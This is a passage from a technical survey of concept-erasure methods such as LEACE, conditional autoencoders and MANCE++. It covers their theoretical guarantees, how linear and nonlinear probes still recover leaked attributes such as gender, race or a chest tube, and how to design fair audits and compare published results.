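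The paper calls a code perfectly guarded if it is independent of Z and no other code computed from X and independent of Z has more information about X. By the theorem, a code has this property if it is independent of Z and the decoder reconstructs X exactly.

1. The code is a function of X, so adding Z to X reveals nothing more about it: I(X; T) = I((X, Z); T). The chain rule splits the right-hand side into I(Z; T) + I(X; T | Z), and independence makes the first part zero.
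2. What remains is I(X; T) = H(X | Z) − H(X | T, Z). This is the uncertainty about the features when only gender is known, minus the uncertainty when the code is known too.
3. With exact reconstruction, the code and gender together determine X. The last term is then zero, and I(X; T) = H(X | Z).
4. For any other independent code T′, the same formula gives I(X; T′) = H(X | Z) − H(X | T′, Z). Entropy cannot be negative, so T′ has at most as much information as T.

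For a fixed gender, each value of U corresponds to exactly one feature vector, so H(X | Z) also equals H(U). The code therefore retains all of U.

The protection against probes comes entirely from independence, which the theorem assumes. The theorem shows that a code meeting both conditions loses nothing that another independent code could have kept, but it gives no reason to expect that training will find such a code.

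### What the theorem leaves open

Training minimizes a weighted sum of two errors, both estimated from samples, and neither reaches zero. Simai and colleagues prove a weaker result for imperfect reconstruction. If the mean squared reconstruction error is at most ε, and a change in the features changes the recovered U by at most L times as much, then U can be recovered from the code and the concept with a mean squared error of at most L²ε. They do not prove a similar limit on leakage when the code is only approximately independent of the concept.

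Simai and colleagues detected some remaining dependence on race when they ran permutation tests on codes for held-out tweets. In a permutation test, researchers shuffle the concept labels many times and check whether the real HSIC is unusually high compared with the shuffled values. They tested 20 separate samples of each size. With 1,000 tweets per sample, the test never rejected independence. With 5,000, it rejected independence in 13 of 20 samples on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. If the codes had been independent of race, it would have done so in about one in 20. The remaining dependence is weak, since HSIC had fallen by a factor of at least 67.

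The assumption that U is independent of the concept is a more basic difficulty. Anything computed from U alone is then also independent of gender. Profession is not independent of gender, so it cannot be fully computed from U. Suppose that the features record a person's gender and one of ten equally common levels of surgical vocabulary, and that the surgeons are the women at the top level and the men at the top three. The level is independent of gender, and the two together reproduce the features, so taking the level as U meets both conditions of the theorem. But at the eighth and ninth levels only the men are surgeons, and a classifier given only the level cannot distinguish them from the women. Its accuracy is at most 90%, compared with 100% on the original features. Among surgeons, the level also still gives some information about gender, because of the conflict described earlier with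 protection within each profession.

Simai and colleagues studied a gradual violation of the assumption in a simulation. They drew three random numbers U₀, U₁ and U₂ for each example and computed a score

s = αU₀ + √(1 − α²) · noise

The concept was the quartile of s, so it had four equally common classes. At α = 0 it was independent of all three numbers, and at α = 1 U₀ completely determined it. A fixed random network turned the three numbers and the concept into 16 features, and the researchers trained a new autoencoder for each of nine values of α.

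A neural-network probe's accuracy at predicting the concept stayed near the chance level of 25% for every α, while U₁ and U₂ remained almost perfectly recoverable from the code. Only U₀ became harder to recover, and it did so gradually. Up to α = 0.5, the code still held most of the information about U₀. This is encouraging for users who care about many properties, few of them related to the concept. In the biographies, though, profession is related to gender, so it corresponds to U₀ and becomes harder to recover when gender is erased.

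### What these methods give up compared with a closed form

LEACE has one solution for a given dataset, the smallest edit that equalises the means. Many codes can satisfy independence, because relabelling the values of an independent code produces another independent code with the same information, and the decoder can adapt to it. The training problems are also non-convex, so different starting weights can lead to codes with different leakage and utility. Akbari and colleagues describe a closed-form guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem.

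All the methods are also much slower than LEACE. On an Nvidia A6000 GPU, Akbari and colleagues measured 483 seconds for Obliviator to reach chance on BERT's features without profession labels, 330 to 535 seconds for FaRM, and 2,290 to 3,279 seconds for KRaM. Simai and colleagues report 549 seconds for their autoencoder on a newer H200 and 1,506 seconds for fifteen rounds of Obliviator. They ran Obliviator on batches of 16,384 examples, whereas its developers processed the whole dataset at once, so whether the autoencoder is faster depends on the implementation.

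Most of the methods also replace the original feature space. LEACE and LEOPARD return vectors that an existing classifier or the next layer of a network can still take as input, though it may work less well on them. FaRM, KRaM and Obliviator produce new coordinates, so any downstream model has to be retrained. The autoencoder also produces new codes, but its decoder can turn them back into BERT vectors, using the same gender for everyone. These vectors depend only on the codes, so they cannot contain more information about gender than the codes do. A new classifier predicted profession from the converted vectors with 80.0% accuracy, almost as well as from the original features. That is higher than the 74% from the codes in the erasure experiment, even though decoding cannot add information. The two experiments may have used different penalties, or the probe on the codes may have missed some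 of the information in them. Simai and colleagues do not report how well a new probe could predict gender from the converted vectors.

LEACE also provides an exact guarantee for the data used to fit it, because it makes the class means in that sample equal. An equivalent guarantee for independence would require the women and men in the sample to have exactly the same edited vectors in the same proportions. This is impossible if the encoder gives every biography a different vector, since a sufficiently flexible probe can always memorise which vectors belong to women. Independence therefore has to be a claim about the population the biographies came from, and a finite sample can only provide evidence for it.

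## Testing an erasure, and what no test can establish

A linear probe that scores at chance is not evidence of erasure if the researcher trained and scored it on the same features used to fit LEACE. If LEACE erases gender, for example, women and men in that sample have the same mean features, so the best logistic regression gives everyone the same score and its AUROC is exactly 0.5. He and colleagues ran this check on celebrity photographs, with 85 pairs of attributes and four encoders, and the AUROC was exactly 0.5 every time. On photographs of people who were not in the data used to fit LEACE, new linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the encoder, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

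The neural networks succeeded because LEACE leaves nonlinear information in place. The linear probes beat chance because LEACE equalises the means of a sample, which differ slightly from the means of the population.

### Why linear leakage returns on new data

He and colleagues estimate how large this error is. Rescale the features so that within each class they are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Let δ be the true difference between the class means, and δ + ξ the difference in a sample of n examples, a share p of which have the concept. Each of the d entries of the error ξ then has variance

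1/(np) + 1/(n(1 − p)) = 1/(np(1 − p))

LEACE removes the direction of δ + ξ instead of the direction of δ. Since δ + ξ has no component perpendicular to itself, δ equals −ξ in all the perpendicular directions. The difference that survives in the population is therefore pure estimation error in d − 1 dimensions, with a squared length of about

(d − 1)/(np(1 − p))

This does not depend on how strongly the features originally encoded the concept, as long as the original difference was large compared with the error. If the classes are normally distributed, a linear score along the surviving difference has an AUROC of

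Φ(√((d − 1)/(2np(1 − p))))

For 768 features and a concept that half the people have, this is 0.89 with 1,000 examples, 0.65 with 10,000 and 0.55 with 100,000.

A real attacker does worse because they must also estimate the surviving direction. If they use the difference between class means in m new examples, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about √(m/(n + m)). With n = 10,000 examples for the eraser and m = 2,500 for the attacker, the cosine is 0.45, and the AUROC falls from 0.65 to 0.57.

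When one class is rare, np(1 − p) is roughly the number of examples in that class, so a large dataset can still give a poor estimate. In the hospital study, the data used to fit TC-LEACE included only about 100 X-rays with a chest tube but no pneumothorax. On new patients without a pneumothorax, a logistic regression could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.651.

### Separate data for the eraser and the attacker

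An audit has to fit the eraser on data that excludes the attacker's examples. He et al. divide the patients into five folds and use each in turn as the test set. They split the remaining patients into part A (80%) and part B (20%), and set aside a tenth of each part for validation.

| Model | Trained on | Chosen on | Scored on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | A | – | – |
| In-sample linear probe | A | – | A |
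| Classifiers for the diagnosis | A | Validation part of A | Test fold |
| Attackers | B | Validation part of B | Test fold |

The split imitates one hospital releasing edited features to another, whose own records show which of its patients had a tube. All images of a patient stay on the same side of every split, because otherwise an attacker could score well by recognising a patient from the training data.

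The attackers train from scratch on the edited features, because new probes may succeed even where the probes used in the erasure fail. The attackers have only a quarter as many examples as the eraser. Nonlinear probes need many examples, so an attacker with more labeled examples might recover more of the erased information.

### Several families of attackers

One kind of probe can miss leakage that another would find. Simai and colleagues trained their main probe three times from different starting weights and kept the highest score. They also tested the edited features with a second neural network, a kernel machine with seven settings, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with two settings.

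The ranking of the attackers changed between datasets. On the tweets labelled by whether they mention another user, where guessing scores 50.1%, the nearest-neighbour classifier predicted race with 57.3% accuracy, the kernel machine with 56.0% and the second network with 52.9%. On the tweets labelled by sentiment, where guessing scores 63.1%, the network did best, with 64.1%, and the nearest-neighbour classifier did worst, with 62.4%. An audit with only one of these attackers would have missed the strongest attack on at least one dataset.

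Even when every attacker is useless, the highest of their test scores will usually be above chance. He and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the attacker on validation data and then reporting its test score. This works only if the validation set is large enough. Theirs contained between one and nine images with a tube but no pneumothorax, too few to compare attackers within a diagnosis, so they chose by overall AUROC instead. For two of their encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, this rule sometimes picked the logistic regression. The reported AUROCs within a diagnosis were 0.671 and 0.648, compared with 0.723 and 0.731 for the neural network alone.

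They also measured how well an attacker could score by chance. They shuffled the tube labels within each diagnosis in the attacker's training data, repeated the attack twenty times, and took the 97.5th percentile of the scores. This was 0.578 on the X-rays, so the AUROC of 0.771 after LEACE is clear evidence of leakage, while a score of 0.55 would not have been.

### Attacks within task classes and two measures of utility

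If the task and the concept are associated, useful features cannot be linearly guarded both overall and within each task class, so an audit has to measure leakage at both levels. To measure leakage within classes, the attacker is also given the task label. He et al. average the AUROCs of the classes, weighting each class by its number of pairs of one example with the concept and one without. They also recommend reporting each class separately, since the average can be near 0.5 even when the attack succeeds in one class.

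A common shortcut is to compare the overall attack's AUROC with the AUROC achievable from the task label alone, which is 0.886 for the X-rays. A higher score proves that the features contain information beyond the label, but a lower score is inconclusive, because the attack may separate patients with the same diagnosis well and patients with different diagnoses badly.

Overall scores can also mislead someone choosing between erasers. The overall attack did better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, but within a diagnosis it did almost equally well after both. If recipients are allowed to learn the diagnosis, the overall scores make TC-LEACE look worse than it is.

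A hospital needs to measure utility with both a linear classifier and a neural network because recipients may use either. LEACE made pneumothorax much harder for the linear classifier to detect but hardly affected the neural network. If the hospital tested only the neural network, it would not notice how much the edit harms recipients who use logistic regression, and if it tested only the linear classifier, it might reject an edit that does little harm to most recipients.

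### Testing for dependence without a probe

A permutation test checks for dependence without training an attacker. Simai and colleagues ran one using HSIC. On unedited BERT features, it detected dependence on race in every sample of 1,000 tweets. On the edited features, it detected dependence in only 4 of 20 samples of 2,000 tweets from each dataset.

An auditor who stopped at 1,000 tweets would have found no dependence in either dataset, yet the nearest-neighbour classifier beat guessing by seven points on one of them. The test is still a useful addition because poor training cannot make it fail. Its power depends on sample size and kernel width, so an audit should report both.

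### Why published rankings are hard to compare

MANCE++ and the conditional autoencoder each have the best results in their own papers, ahead of Obliviator. Neither paper tests the other's method. Both methods erase gender from the biographies, but under different conditions.

| | Avitan and colleagues | Simai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Method | MANCE++ | Conditional autoencoder |
| Language models | 13, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters | BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek 7B, LLaMA 3.2 1B |
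| Features | Layer halfway through the model | Summary vector for BERT, average over tokens for the others |
| Probe for gender | 128 hidden units, up to 200 steps | Five hidden layers of 128 units, up to 200 epochs, highest of three |
| Limit on lost accuracy | 1, 3, 5 or 10 points | None, shown as a curve |
| Result reported | Round closest to chance within the limit | Best of five runs |

Only LLaMA 3.2 1B appears in both studies, and the results for Obliviator don't give a common baseline for comparing them either. Akbari and colleagues report that Obliviator brings gender accuracy close to chance, whereas Avitan and colleagues find that it doesn't reach chance on any of their 13 models when profession accuracy is allowed to fall by at most 5 points.

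One can try to apply these limits to the autoencoder. A classifier predicts profession from the original BERT features with 80.5% accuracy. With the weakest independence penalties that Simai and colleagues tried, its accuracy on the autoencoder's codes is 76% to 77%, a drop of about 3.5 to 4.5 points, which exceeds the limits of 1 and 3 points. With the penalty that lowers gender accuracy to 54.7%, profession accuracy is 72.3%, a drop of 8.2 points, which only the 10-point limit allows. MANCE++ reached chance on 12 of 13 models within the 5-point limit.

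This suggests an advantage for MANCE++ but falls well short of proving one. Its gender probe was weaker, and Avitan and colleagues used only 12,000 examples per setting, fewer than the autoencoder processes in a single training batch. With more biographies, their probes might have found more gender information and detected a larger loss of profession information. A fair comparison would run both methods on the same features and give the same attackers the same data.

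Small test sets also make the results for MANCE imprecise. With 2,400 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy (its typical sampling error) is about one percentage point, twice the half-point margin within which a text setting counts as "at chance". For the photographs, with only 300 test images, the standard error can reach 2.9 points.

When a concept is rare, it can leak without raising a probe's accuracy above the majority share. Suppose 10% of people wear glasses, and one edited feature flags 20% of people, including 80% of those with glasses. Only 40% of the flagged people wear glasses, so "no glasses" is the best guess even for them, and no probe using this feature can beat 90% accuracy. The flag still has an AUROC of 0.83. A leakage of zero percentage points is therefore weaker evidence of erasure for a rare attribute than for gender, where the groups are nearly equal in size.

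The average leakage of a method also depends on its coverage, the number of settings in which it stays within the limit on damage. Comparing two methods only on the settings that both cover would remove this effect, as long as the paper also reports how many settings each one fails. Other papers use different scales. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* uses linear probes to measure concepts and accuracy in the worst-off group to measure utility, so its results are not comparable with those for MANCE or the autoencoder.

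### Guarantees, proofs and failed attacks

LEACE's guarantee covers every linear probe, including ones nobody has trained, but only on the examples used to fit the edit.

The theorem behind the conditional autoencoder concerns a whole population. If the code is independent of gender in that population, no probe of any kind can predict gender from it, even for people whose biographies have not been written yet. The theorem does not show that a particular code meets this condition. No finite sample can show it either, because a code could always alternate between women and men, as odd and even numbers do, too finely for a given test to detect.

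A failed attack tests only one trained probe. If that probe scores 54% on 2,400 biographies, its accuracy on similar biographies is probably between 52% and 56%, but another probe could do better. A successful attack is more conclusive, because one probe that reliably beats chance on new data shows that the features still contain the concept.

### The cryptographic argument

Belrose and colleagues conjecture in *LEACE* that nonlinear erasure is intractable unless we know how the data arose, because they suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it from the original features. If the features contained the concept in encrypted form, no one could extract it in a reasonable time under standard assumptions about computation.

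A perfect conditional autoencoder can also serve as a perfect gender classifier. Suppose we decode a woman's code twice, once as a woman and once as a man. The first decoding reproduces her features exactly. Because the code is independent of gender, some man has the same code, so the second decoding produces his features. These differ from hers, since the theorem assumes that features determine gender. The gender that reproduces the original features is therefore the person's own. If gender were encrypted so well that no practical program could read it, no practical program could be a perfect autoencoder of this kind.

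Encryption is a problem only when one encrypted number holds both gender and something worth keeping, such as profession. If some features held only encrypted gender, the eraser could delete them. An attacker without the key could not read the combined number either, so the danger comes from an attacker who has the key when the eraser does not.

Features from ordinary encoders are probably far from this worst case. Later layers have to decode information before they can use it, so training is unlikely to make an encoder encrypt gender. A small neural network predicts gender from BERT's features with over 99% accuracy. The conjecture therefore does not imply that removing gender from BERT's features is infeasible. It is more relevant when an encoder's supplier might have deliberately hidden a concept in it.

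The exception for known data matters mainly in simulations. If a known program generates both the features and the concept, a researcher may be able to cut the causal link between them and regenerate the features. For the biographies, researchers know the encoder's weights but not how people came to write about women and men differently.

### How much a perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) uses information theory, without considering computing time, to study how much information can survive when the edited features are fully independent of the concept. It also examines which data distributions and edits allow an eraser to reach that limit.

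For discrete features that determine gender, the limit is H(X | Z), the uncertainty about a person's features that remains when their gender is known. The conditional autoencoder reaches this limit under its theorem's assumptions, but for some other distributions no fixed function of the features can reach it.

Suppose half the people are women, whose features take two values equally often, and half are men, whose features take three other values equally often. Then H(X | Z) is 1.29 bits. An edit whose output is independent of gender has to give each output to the same share of women as of men. Merging values can produce outputs that cover none, half or all of the women, and none, a third, two thirds or all of the men. Only none and all match, so the edit has to give everyone the same output, which destroys all the information.

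A randomised edit can do better. It replaces each person's value with a pair, a woman's value followed by a man's, in which one is the person's own and the other is drawn at random from the other group. Each of the six possible pairs is then as common among women as among men, so the pair carries no information about gender. Anyone who knows the person's gender can read the original value from the pair, so the edit keeps the full 1.29 bits.

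This construction requires knowing both distributions exactly, which is unrealistic for BERT's features because almost every biography has its own vector. It also shows that information about the features does not guarantee utility. A profession classifier that receives only the pair cannot determine which of the two values is genuine, so it may predict profession much less accurately than one would expect from H(X | Z).
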